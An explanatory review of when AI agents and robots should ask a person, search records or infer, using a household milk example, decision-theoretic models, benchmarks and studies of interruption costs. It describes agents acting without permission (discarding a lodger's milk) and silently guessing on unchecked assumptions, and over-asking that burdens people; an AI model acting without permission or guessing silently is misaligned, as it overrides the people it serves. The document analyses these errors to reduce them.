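# When AI agents and robots should ask a person rather than look things up or infer

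## What an agent chooses between: asking, looking up and inferring

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a person and chooses the steps itself. Some agents work entirely in software, writing code or planning travel, and others control a robot. Both kinds regularly face an information gap, which is something the agent doesn't know but needs to know to do the task properly. Gaps are common because people leave out of their instructions what seems obvious to them and what they haven't thought about yet. The agent can ask someone, look the answer up, or infer it and carry on.

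Suppose a household tells its robot to throw out the old milk, and the robot finds two cartons in the fridge. It can read the dates to see which one has expired, and check the council's website to see which bin takes drinks cartons. Both steps count as looking up, which means getting the missing information from sensors, records, files or the web without a person's help. Nobody told the robot to empty the carton into the sink first. If it does so because most people do, it is inferring, which means acting on the most likely answer without checking it. But someone in the house may be saving the sour milk for pancakes, and if nobody wrote that plan down, the robot has to ask to find out.

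### Where the answer lies

A software agent's obvious first step is to search existing records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. An instruction may omit the longest acceptable delivery time, but earlier orders may contain it. Similarly, a coding agent unsure how a feature should behave may find the answer in the software's tests or past issue reports. But the agent does not know beforehand whether the record exists. If a search finds nothing, the agent may have missed the right entry, or nobody may have made one. Each further failed search makes it more likely that the entry does not exist.

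Robots have fewer records to go on and must get much of what they need from their surroundings. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots with coding agents in terms of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to reach the user (the person who gave the agent its task). A coding agent can read and search its text files exactly, whereas a robot's cameras supply partial, momentary views that the harness has to assemble into a lasting picture of the room. Looking something up therefore takes a robot movement as well as time, even if it only has to turn a carton round.

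Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, separate two situations in which a robot cannot tell which object a person means. In the first, the detail that would identify the object is in the room but the camera has not captured it, perhaps because another object hides the label or the print is too small to read from that distance. The robot then needs a better view. In the second, the robot has seen everything relevant but does not know what the person prefers, so it needs to ask. Liu and Yang therefore conclude that not every ambiguity should trigger a question. They argue that a reply can help the robot choose among objects it has already seen but cannot show it an object that has never come into view. That is a little too strict as a general rule, since a person can say "it's behind the juice", although the robot would still have to go and look.

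An agent can sometimes wait, too. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) gives the example of a robot that cannot see the answer it needs because picnickers are sitting in the way. The robot could move its camera, shift whatever blocks the view, wait until the picnickers stand up, or ask politely. It must first recognise what information is missing and why, and then choose among these options with some understanding of what sort of information each can yield.

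Other questions can be answered from common practice, such as whether to empty the carton before binning it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current agents, learn many such conventions from very large collections of text. Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, give this breadth of knowledge as a reason for using language models in robots. Inferring works best for these questions because the agent does not have to ask or look anything up, and its guess is usually right. It can fail when a household departs from common practice, as when someone wants to keep sour milk for pancakes.

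The remaining information is in somebody's head, and it may be a preference, an intention or a permission. Whether anyone wants the sour milk is a matter of preference. Whether "old" meant the carton past its date or the one that has been open longest is a matter of the user's intention. Whether the robot may throw out a lodger's carton is a matter of permission. Thea, the robot harness that Wang and colleagues built, has a tool for asking the user questions, and they list similar uses for it: choosing between lookalike objects, confirming a borderline action and getting permission to touch something personal. The tool is a last resort, for use after the robot has consulted its stored picture of the room and its current camera views.

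Permission differs from the other two because an agent can't get it by guessing correctly. When an agent correctly guesses a preference, it serves the person as well as if it had asked, and takes less of their time. But if it throws away the lodger's milk after correctly guessing that the lodger would agree, it has still acted without permission.

Information can move between these places over time. Thea saves settled answers as standing preferences so that the robot does not ask the same question twice, which puts into a record what was once only in someone's head. People also write down preferences without thinking of an agent, and Wang, Liu and Wang mention emails, calendars and notes. Stored answers go stale, since a household that agreed last month to throw something out may now want it for pancakes.

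An agent may also lack several pieces of information for one task, and getting one may help it ask a better question about another. Liu and Yang describe a robot that has to fetch one of several medicine boxes. Before it reads the labels, it can ask only about colours and positions, but afterwards it can ask for the medicine by name. They also point out that a person may know things about an object that its appearance does not reveal. For example, if someone has poured fresh milk into an old bottle, the robot may read the date correctly but wrongly conclude that the milk is old.

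### When the agent needs hands

An agent may need a person to act rather than to provide knowledge. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) sorts the questions that a robot should decline to answer, and one category is questions that require physical action, such as opening a container. A robot with a camera but no arm needs someone to open the fridge, and can then read the date itself.

Driverless taxis are a simpler example. According to Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026), a Waymo car cannot drive on while a door is open, and in a pilot programme in Atlanta the company alerts nearby delivery drivers and pays them to shut it. The car could not solve this problem by searching or inferring. But a request for physical help still interrupts the person, just as a question does. It takes time and attention, and may use up some goodwill.

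### Who can be asked, and who is near

The user is the natural person to ask about their own intentions. But users often delegate a task so they can think about something else, and they don't always know the answer. In the milk example, the person who gave the instruction may not be the one planning the pancakes.

An agent needs to explain little to colleagues, who work alongside it towards the same end, but more to bystanders. A bystander is someone within reach who did not give the task and gains nothing from it. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), on robots that seek help in city streets, notes that members of a human-robot team share a goal and know the task, whereas a passer-by's willingness to help depends on what they are doing at the moment and how far they trust the robot. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) uses the word "bystander" for people who happen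 to be in the same space as the robot but share neither its task nor its goal. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) includes the bystander in its list of human roles, as someone who can take part in a few of the available actions but most likely doesn't know beforehand which. Bystanders also have limited useful information to give an agent. A stranger can say whether the lift is working, for example, but doesn't know which of two parcels the sender meant.

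Some companies pay people to answer their machines' questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who respond when a car requests specific information. The car's driving system can use or reject their advice, and the assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Such staff know the vehicle and the work, and answering is their job, so a question uses up little of their goodwill. It still takes their time. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

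Who counts as nearby depends on the agent. A nearby person is anyone it can reach while it works, in the same place or the same digital workspace, whether or not that person is the user. For a robot that needs physical help, distance in metres matters. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) deals with robots that meet obstacles such as a closed door and must find a helper. The helper then has to come to the spot, and people will go only so far out of their way. For a software agent, a colleague on another continent who reads messages promptly is nearer than a user in the next room who has gone into a meeting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's assistants are 8,500 miles away, in the Philippines. Waymo gives the median delay on the connection to its staff abroad as about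 a quarter of a second each way, so they can advise a car on confusing roadworks, but they can't come and shut a door.

Several agents may also depend on the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang describe two coding agents working for one developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions need the developer's attention. While waiting, each agent can work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, or keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

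### Two errors, and why they trade against each other

Over-asking means asking a person questions that the agent could have settled itself or whose answers would change nothing, as when the robot asks what date is on the carton. Hunt and colleagues warn that too many questions overload a human operator. Where several agents share one person, a needless question from one may delay a necessary question from another.

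Silent guessing is acting on an unchecked assumption when the agent should have asked. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books a room based on an agent's plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car. Users notice over-asking at once, but they may not notice a silent guess for weeks, or ever if it happens to be right, so their complaints probably understate how often agents guess silently relative to how often they over-ask.

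An agent can act without asking and still reduce the risk of a wrong guess. It can state its assumptions, which gives the user a chance to object. Song and colleagues distinguish agents that do this from agents that don't. An agent can also cover several possible answers at once. If asked how to limit a child's time on a tablet, it can give instructions for several makes instead of asking which one the family owns. Neither approach helps much when the action is irreversible. If a robot pours milk down the sink and leaves a note saying it assumed nobody wanted it, the user learns of the assumption too late to save the milk.

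Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because most agents that ask at all do so when their confidence falls below a threshold. In an invented example, the robot finds 100 items in the fridge over a year that it is 85 per cent sure nobody wants. If it asks only when it is less than 80 per cent sure, it throws out all 100 without asking, including about 15 that somebody did want. If the threshold is 90 per cent, it asks about all 100. It saves the 15 but also asks 85 questions that only confirm what it was about to do. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a saved item and an interruption matter. Decision models weigh the burden of interrupting someone against the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without one.

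The arithmetic assumes that an agent that is "85 per cent sure" is right 85 times in 100. How closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right is called its calibration. A robot that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time exceeds even the stricter threshold, so it keeps guessing without asking. An underconfident robot asks the household about things it already has right. Calibration can also vary with the kind of gap, so an agent may know how reliably it reads dates but misjudge how well it guesses what people want. Even good calibration doesn't help with a gap the agent never noticed.

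Good calibration is also not enough. An agent that reports 85 per cent confidence on every item, and is right about 85 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 15 in every 100 to ask about. Changing the confidence threshold for asking only trades unnecessary questions for wrong guesses, or the reverse. To reduce both, the agent has to tell the doubtful cases from the safe ones, which usually takes more information, such as the shopping list or a record that this household makes pancakes.

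### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied this choice in several ways. Decision models calculate what an ideal agent would do, given a penalty for asking and the probability of a mistake. Experiments on people can supply some of those numbers, and preference-learning experiments compare ways of choosing which question to ask. Laboratory studies with robots test different thresholds for asking in situations the researchers set up, while deployments in offices and on streets show how people responded when a robot asked them for something during their day.

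For software agents, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in which a simulated person, usually a language model, answers the agent's questions. Because no real person is interrupted, these tests reveal more about whether agents ask than about how much asking burdens people. Researchers also run training experiments to try to change when an agent asks. Usage data show how often agents stop to ask in real work, but seldom whether they needed to. Developers' written rules describe how a company intends its agents to behave.

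## Decision models: when a question is worth its cost

If a robot asks a person whenever its confidence drops below 90 per cent, someone must have chosen that threshold. Decision models derive it from the harm mistakes would do and the burden of interrupting someone. They come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

### What an answer is worth

In the old milk example, suppose the household assigns a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, to throwing out a carton that somebody wanted, 2 to keeping a carton that nobody wanted, and 1 to a question. Let p be the probability that somebody wants the milk. If the robot discards the carton without asking, its expected loss (the average over many such cartons) is 10p. If it keeps the carton, the expected loss is 2(1 − p). A robot that cannot ask should therefore discard the milk when p is below 1/6 and keep it when p is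 above.

If the robot can ask someone who always answers correctly, the value of information is the expected cost of the mistakes it would otherwise make, which is the smaller of 10p and 2(1 − p). Asking is worthwhile when that value exceeds 1, which requires p to be between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1 the robot should throw the milk out, and above 0.5 it should leave it where it is. The value of information peaks at about 1.67, when p = 1/6, so the robot should never ask if a question costs 2.

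The range is lopsided because throwing out milk somebody wants is five times as bad as keeping milk nobody wants. A robot that is 85 per cent sure nobody wants the milk should ask before throwing it out. A robot that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance somebody wants it is much less sure, but it should keep the carton without asking, because the worst that can happen is that the shelf smells.

A question is worth less if the person might answer it wrongly. At p = 0.2, a robot that doesn't ask should keep the milk, at an expected cost of 1.6. If it asks someone whose answers are right 90 per cent of the time and does what they say, it will throw out wanted milk in 2 cases out of 100 and keep unwanted milk in 8. Its expected cost falls to 0.36, so the answer is worth 1.24 and the robot should still ask. If the answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, the expected cost is 0.72 and the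 answer is worth 0.88, which is less than the question costs. At this value of p, the robot should ask only if the person's answers are right more than about 83 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic can handle permission if the costs include acting without it. Suppose the carton belongs to the lodger, and discarding it without asking costs 3 even when the lodger doesn't want it. Keeping the milk is then always better than discarding it without asking. But keeping unwanted milk costs 2 and asking costs only 1, so the robot should ask even when it is sure the lodger will agree.

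### Horvitz's two thresholds

LookOut, a Microsoft Research program from the 1990s, used a rule of this kind. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how it analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could act by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted that, or do nothing and leave the user to click on its icon.

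Each option has one utility, or degree of benefit, if the user has the goal and another if not. Horvitz weights the two utilities by how likely each case is. If g is the probability that the user has the goal, judging by the message, the expected utility of acting is

g × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − g) × (utility of an unwanted action)

Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form. Plotted against the probability of the goal, each option is a straight line, and the best choice at any point is the option whose line is highest. Doing nothing is best at low probabilities, where the user almost certainly doesn't want help, and acting is best at high ones. Asking is usually best somewhere in between, because an unnecessary question bothers people less than an unwanted action, but a question also delays an action they did want.

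The lines cross at two thresholds, so the program only has to compare its probability with two numbers. In the milk example, the robot does nothing until it is 50 per cent sure that nobody wants the carton, asks between 50 and 90 per cent, and discards the carton above that. If questions are burdensome enough, the line for asking falls below the point where the other two cross, and asking is never the best choice.

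These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a rush loses more if the program doesn't help, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also recorded how long several users looked at a message before they opened the scheduler. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

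LookOut could also avoid asking a question by doing less. When it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week. A less specific action like this does little harm if it is wrong, so asking first has less benefit.

Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut shows that a program can use such a rule, but Horvitz does not report whether people who used the rule were better off than people who didn't.

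### Doubt and stakes

LookOut handled one kind of goal, but an agent built on a language model may face any request. Recent methods for such agents prompt the model for the probabilities. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes several questions, generates possible answers to each, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. A question's value is the increase in the expected utility of the agent's best action, averaged over the possible answers. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

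Dong and colleagues compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the agent's confidence passes a threshold. They had to tune the threshold by hand for each task and each penalty for asking. The value-of-information rule needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks included guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. With a single confidence threshold, an agent would stop asking at the same level of confidence in both tasks, although a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as much.

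Other methods look for the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer would reduce uncertainty the most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a model according to how far an answer shifts its probabilities towards the user's true goal, and give zero reward for not asking. The reward doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do or the burden on the person.

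In the milk example, an answer that removes more uncertainty can save the household less. A reliable answer removes the most uncertainty at p = 0.5, where it carries one bit of information and saves 1. At p = 1/6 it carries only about 0.65 bits but saves 1.67. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested their system, REVOIR, with each measure on a set of ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the information-gain version and a version that asked until its uncertainty fell to a set level gave answers nearly as correct as those of the value-of-information version, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

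### Missing details in a tool call

Software agents do much of their work by calling tools, programs that accept a fixed set of parameters, such as a date or a file name. An unclear request often leaves some parameters blank. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2025), Suri, Mathur and colleagues decide which blanks to ask about by calculating the expected value of perfect information, which is what a completely reliable answer would be worth. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) had already used this idea to rank clarifying questions about a written post by how much more complete the likely answers would make the post.

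Suri and colleagues' agent lists the possible tool calls and gives each a probability of being exactly what the user meant. A parameter that the user specified counts as certain. One with n possible values gives each of them a probability of 1/n, and the agent multiplies these figures across parameters. The value of a question is then

EVPI(q) = expected probability of the best call after the answer − probability of the best call now

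Say a user books a flight without mentioning which of three cabin classes they want or whether they have a bag to check. If the six possible bookings are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/6. Learning the cabin class raises the probability of the agent's best guess to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Learning about the bag raises it only to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent asks about the cabin first.

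The list of permitted values can also make a question unnecessary. Suri and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to call "Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex. Only one has a work number, so the agent can tell which Alex the user means without asking.

The method makes some strong simplifications. It assumes that every value is equally likely, so it gives first class a one-third probability, although most people fly it less often than that. It also counts a call as either entirely right or wrong, so a mistake about the meal is as bad as a mistake about the date, and the agent tends to ask first about whichever parameter has the most options.

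Its cost term discourages repeated questions but does not account for the burden of interrupting a person. The penalty is proportional to how often the agent has already asked about the same parameter, so the first question about each one carries no penalty. The agent stops asking when the value of the best remaining question is less than a tenth of the current best call's probability. But a reliable answer about a parameter with two equally likely values doubles that probability, so a first question always passes the test. The agent will therefore ask once about every open parameter, however trivial, unless it reaches its confidence cut-off or its limit on questions.

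The method still worked fairly well when Suri and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on requests with missing details, using a language model to play the user. The agent got 59.7 per cent of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. An agent with the same information about the tools, but without the calculation, got 55.7 per cent right and asked 2.56. Turning on the penalty for repeats cut the number of questions by 18 to 27 per cent and changed accuracy by less than 3 per cent, so many of the questions it removed had been redundant. The agent still asked about one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

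### Searching while the question waits

In these models, an answer arrives as soon as the agent asks. In practice, the person may be busy, and the agent may be able to find the answer itself in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues include both possibilities in a model of the procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase.

In each time period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, such as calculating each supplier's total price. The task is complete when the agent has done all this work and has the information. The person is available in each period with probability a and, if available, answers at most one question. A question stays open until the person answers it, but the agent can withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

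In the model, each period of delay costs w and each search costs c. Submitting a question costs κ because the notification interrupts the person, and answering it costs a further η for the person's time.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let r be the probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

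q(k) = rα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability that the records contain the answer, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the records contain the answer. With r = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.30 on the first search, 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.04 after four.

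Now consider an agent that has finished its other work and has already submitted its question, but the person is away. Wang and colleagues prove that it should search again only if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

The left side is the expected saving. A successful search saves the person the time it takes to answer, worth η, and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods, each with a cost of w. In the paper's example, w and η are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the bracket equals 3. After four failures, another search has an expected saving of 0.129, which is more than its cost, c. After five, the saving is 0.067, which is less than c, so the agent should wait.

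The notification cost κ does not appear in this condition because the agent has already incurred it, but κ strongly affects when the agent should first ask. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should ask immediately if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8 and after six if κ is 60.

### Why a busy agent should ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask a person when it has other work to do. They set w, κ and η to 1, c to 0.1 and a to 0.5, and assume that a single search reveals whether the records hold the answer. If the probability that they do is between 0.42 and 0.525, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one unit of work left should ask straight away. At a probability of 0.5, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with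 that extra work.

A busy agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, so asking may not delay anything, whereas a search would take time it could have spent working. An idle agent has no other work to do, so a promising search is the best use of its time.

Allowing an agent to withdraw questions has a similar effect. An agent that must stop searching once it asks has a reason to search first, because asking ends its chance to find the answer itself. That reason disappears if it can keep searching after it asks. With the same numbers and a probability of 0.5, the option to withdraw lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while notifications add 0.50 and answers add 0.25.

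Wang and colleagues found that both effects persist in more general versions of the model. When the agent could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88 per cent of the settings they tried. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and also raised the number of answers in 19 to 40 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

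That seems right, but the saving in the worked example is small. The person's burden rises by 0.75 to save 0.80 on the task, and if the burden of each notification were 1.1 instead of 1, the saving would vanish. Whether the person would accept this trade-off depends on whether they care about the purchase as much as the model implies.

### Several agents, one person

When several agents share one person, answering one agent also makes the others wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from one task at a time, based on the question's urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, can always rank the questions in the best order.

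Their counterexample has three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period, and its answer is in the records with probability 0.75. For task B, the delay cost is 1 and the probability is 0.10. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 against 6.135 for starting with B. Adding task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and an answer that only the person knows, reverses the order of A and B. Starting with B now has an expected total cost of 7.360, against 7.650 for starting with A. The order changes because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C.

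Reversals like this are rare. In 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should go first in 2.0 per cent of cases, and changed the best overall decision in 0.8 per cent. So a simple ranking will usually pick the right question to answer next. Coordination helps more with deciding whether an agent should ask at all.

Wang and colleagues' own method calculates the cost of each task alone and the extra cost when each pair of tasks shares the person. If two tasks both need the person and have no other work left, the extra cost is the smaller delay cost multiplied by the average wait for the person. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the extra cost is 2. The method adds up these extra costs and uses the total to choose what every agent does next. The resulting policy is optimal when no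 more than two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed any more, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the optimum. A version that ignored the price of sharing averaged 1.24 per cent above the optimum and reached 21 per cent in the worst case. Always asking without searching was 30.9 per cent above, and searching exactly once before asking was 43.1 per cent above. Accounting for the price of sharing mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and saved 12.1 per cent with 48 tasks. Agents that ignored each other searched too little and asked too much, because a successful search also helps the agents still waiting in the queue.

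Wang and colleagues then gave procurement tasks to agents running on a language model and used a script to supply the manager's answers. With four tasks, expensive searches and a manager available a quarter of the time, the method saved 11.2 per cent on average compared with the version that ignored sharing. Results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9.4 per cent that the decision model predicts. When the manager was always available, the method saved between 0 and 2 per cent. Someone who runs a few agents and replies promptly has little to gain from a central queue.

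### Assistance games

All of this assumes an agent that cares about the person's interests. Assistance games make that assumption explicit, and the agent's reason to ask follows from it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as having two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The idea goes back to work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems and to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the version by Shah and colleagues, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) follows, both players can see the state of the world, but only the human knows what the reward depends on.

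The assistant starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and updates those probabilities as the human acts. Answering a question is one such action, so the assistant needs no separate rule for when to ask. It asks when it expects the answer to raise the shared reward by more than the question lowers it. Because the reward is shared, the human's lost time counts as a loss for the assistant too.

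An assistant that is certain what the human wants therefore has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong. A robot that gives zero probability to anyone wanting sour milk will never ask about it, and no reply could raise that probability under Bayes' rule.

The assistant can also learn from people's unprompted actions, such as putting flour and eggs on the counter next to the old milk. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on how the person would have behaved under each possible goal. For example, "Throw out the old milk" means different things depending on whether the user expects the robot to check first or to act without checking.

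Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR on an assistance game but let the user correct the agent after it acts, so the agent can learn from acting as well as from asking. If the robot puts the carton by the door instead of emptying it into the sink, anyone who wants the milk can rescue it. Suppose a rescue costs 1.5, while losing the milk costs 10. The robot's expected cost without asking is then at most about 0.86, so a question that costs 1 is never worthwhile.

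On the ambiguous questions, when the simulated user could correct its answers, REVOIR relied on corrections and needed fewer exchanges in total, counting both questions and corrections, than every other method in the comparison. In a household cooking simulation where actions were final, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When a standard agent's reasoning effort was increased, it asked for less clarification, but its answers did not consistently improve.

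Most assistance games also keep the human's wishes fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them change between rounds, which again raises the problem of the household that agreed to something last month and has since changed its mind.

### Where the numbers come from

A decision model can be used to prove which choice is best for given inputs, but the inputs have to come from elsewhere, and some errors in them do more harm than others. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.05 chance that somebody wants the milk when the real chance is 0.2. It throws the carton out without asking, at an expected cost of 2, when a question would have cost 1. If the estimate is 0.2 and the real chance is 0.05, it asks at a cost of 1, when discarding the milk would have had an expected cost of 0.5. Overconfidence therefore adds 1 to the expected cost in this example, twice as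 much as the opposite mistake.

Language models are a doubtful source of these probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the probabilities that a model assigns to words, because typos and text length can shift them. Instead, they have the model rate in words how well each possible intention fits the conversation, but this still relies on the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues tested their method with wrong estimates, for example by halving the probability that the records hold the answer. The average cost stayed within 0.74 per cent of the optimum, although individual sets of tasks cost up to 10.3 per cent more than the optimum. The worst results came from underestimating how often the person was available, in which case the version that ignored sharing did better on average.

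Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct and that every successful search finds the right information. Their language-model agents did reject all 276 bundles of documents that lacked the requirement, but the researchers had designed the documents so that a careful reader could tell it was missing. A real order history may contain a specification that was right last year but is now out of date. An agent in the model also can't act on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, so the model compares asking only with looking up.

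The model assumes that the person's availability in each period is independent of the last, but people tend to answer several questions in one sitting and then leave. It also assumes that the tasks' information gaps are unrelated, but a shared cause can make many agents need help at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did with Waymo's cars. A queue that works on an ordinary day may then fail.

The interruption cost is the least certain input. In the milk example, small changes to it have large effects:

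| Cost of a question | Ask when the chance that somebody wants the milk is |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.05 and 0.75 |
| 1 | between 0.10 and 0.50 |
| 1.5 | between 0.15 and 0.25 |
| 2 | never |

The researchers chose their cost figures themselves. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same fixed cost. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count words, giving short messages no cost and longer ones progressively higher costs. Wang and colleagues at least separate the cost of the notification from that of the time spent answering. None of these figures is based on observing people being interrupted, although experiments have measured the time people lose and how much their mood worsens.

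Using one number for the burden of a question also leaves out differences that matter to an agent. The tenth question of the afternoon is probably more of a burden than the first, and a question during a meeting is more disruptive than the same one over coffee. Horvitz's utilities can vary with the user's attention, provided that somebody supplies the values. A single total also doesn't show who bears the burden. When a robot stops a bystander in a corridor, the bystander loses time and the user benefits. A model that adds the two together will recommend the question whenever the user gains more than the bystander loses.

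## Experiments on people: what a question costs them and how they take it

Psychologists and computer scientists have measured some of what people lose when they are interrupted. Most of their experiments time people as they leave a task and return to it, and much of the loss comes after the interruption ends.

### Lost time and extra stress

Even a very short interruption slows people down. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University in which people did a simple seven-step task on a computer. After an interruption of only five seconds, they took longer than normal over the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

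Delays in real offices are much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 office workers over two weeks, including every email and instant-message alert. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as a response. By that measure, people responded to 41 per cent of email alerts and 71 per cent of message alerts.

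People diverted by an email took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the windows they had left. Those who had responded at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes to get back to where they had been in their work. For instant messages, the averages were eight minutes and eleven minutes. In interviews afterwards, people seemed largely unaware of how long this took.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. After 27 per cent of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using. A decision model uses the average time lost to a question, and rare long absences raise that average considerably. An agent that estimates this average from a handful of interruptions will therefore usually put it too low.

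However, these figures probably overstate how much time a person loses to an agent's question. An email alert leads to an inbox full of other things to do, whereas a person can often answer a question on the spot. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone interviewed said they habitually broke off to check their email even without an alert, so they would have lost some of that time anyway.

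When people could choose when to respond, those who waited had time to finish what they were doing, but they took almost as long to resume work as those who switched at once. People went back sooner to windows that were at least three-quarters visible than to windows mostly covered by other windows. This is a reason to put an agent's question beside the user's document rather than on top of it.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a controlled experiment in which 48 people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes, by phone or message, to ask a question. The questions in one round were about human resources, and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party of 240.

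| Average result | No questions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The times leave out the minutes spent on the questions. Interrupted participants finished the emails sooner and made no more errors than uninterrupted ones, but they felt worse. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster and write less to make up for the lost time. This does not happen with every task, since people doing a jigsaw puzzle have finished later when interrupted. When it does happen, an agent that measured only working time could conclude that its questions did no harm, or even helped.

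In this experiment, a question on the same topic as the work saved people no time compared with an unrelated one. This gives little support to the idea that an agent burdens users less by asking about their own project than by asking about something unrelated.

### Better and worse moments to ask

More recent experiments have tested AI assistants that speak up unprompted. Most of these assistants offer help rather than ask for missing information, so the experiments are only a rough guide to the effects of questions, but offers interrupt people in much the same way as questions do.

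In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 people write programs with three versions of a coding assistant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that only responded to requests and 4.6 for the version that offered help unprompted. A third version, which also offered unprompted help but used a visible cursor to show what it was working on, scored 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. However, participants made sense of proactive help faster, in about 19 seconds per contribution, compared with 35 seconds when they had asked for it.

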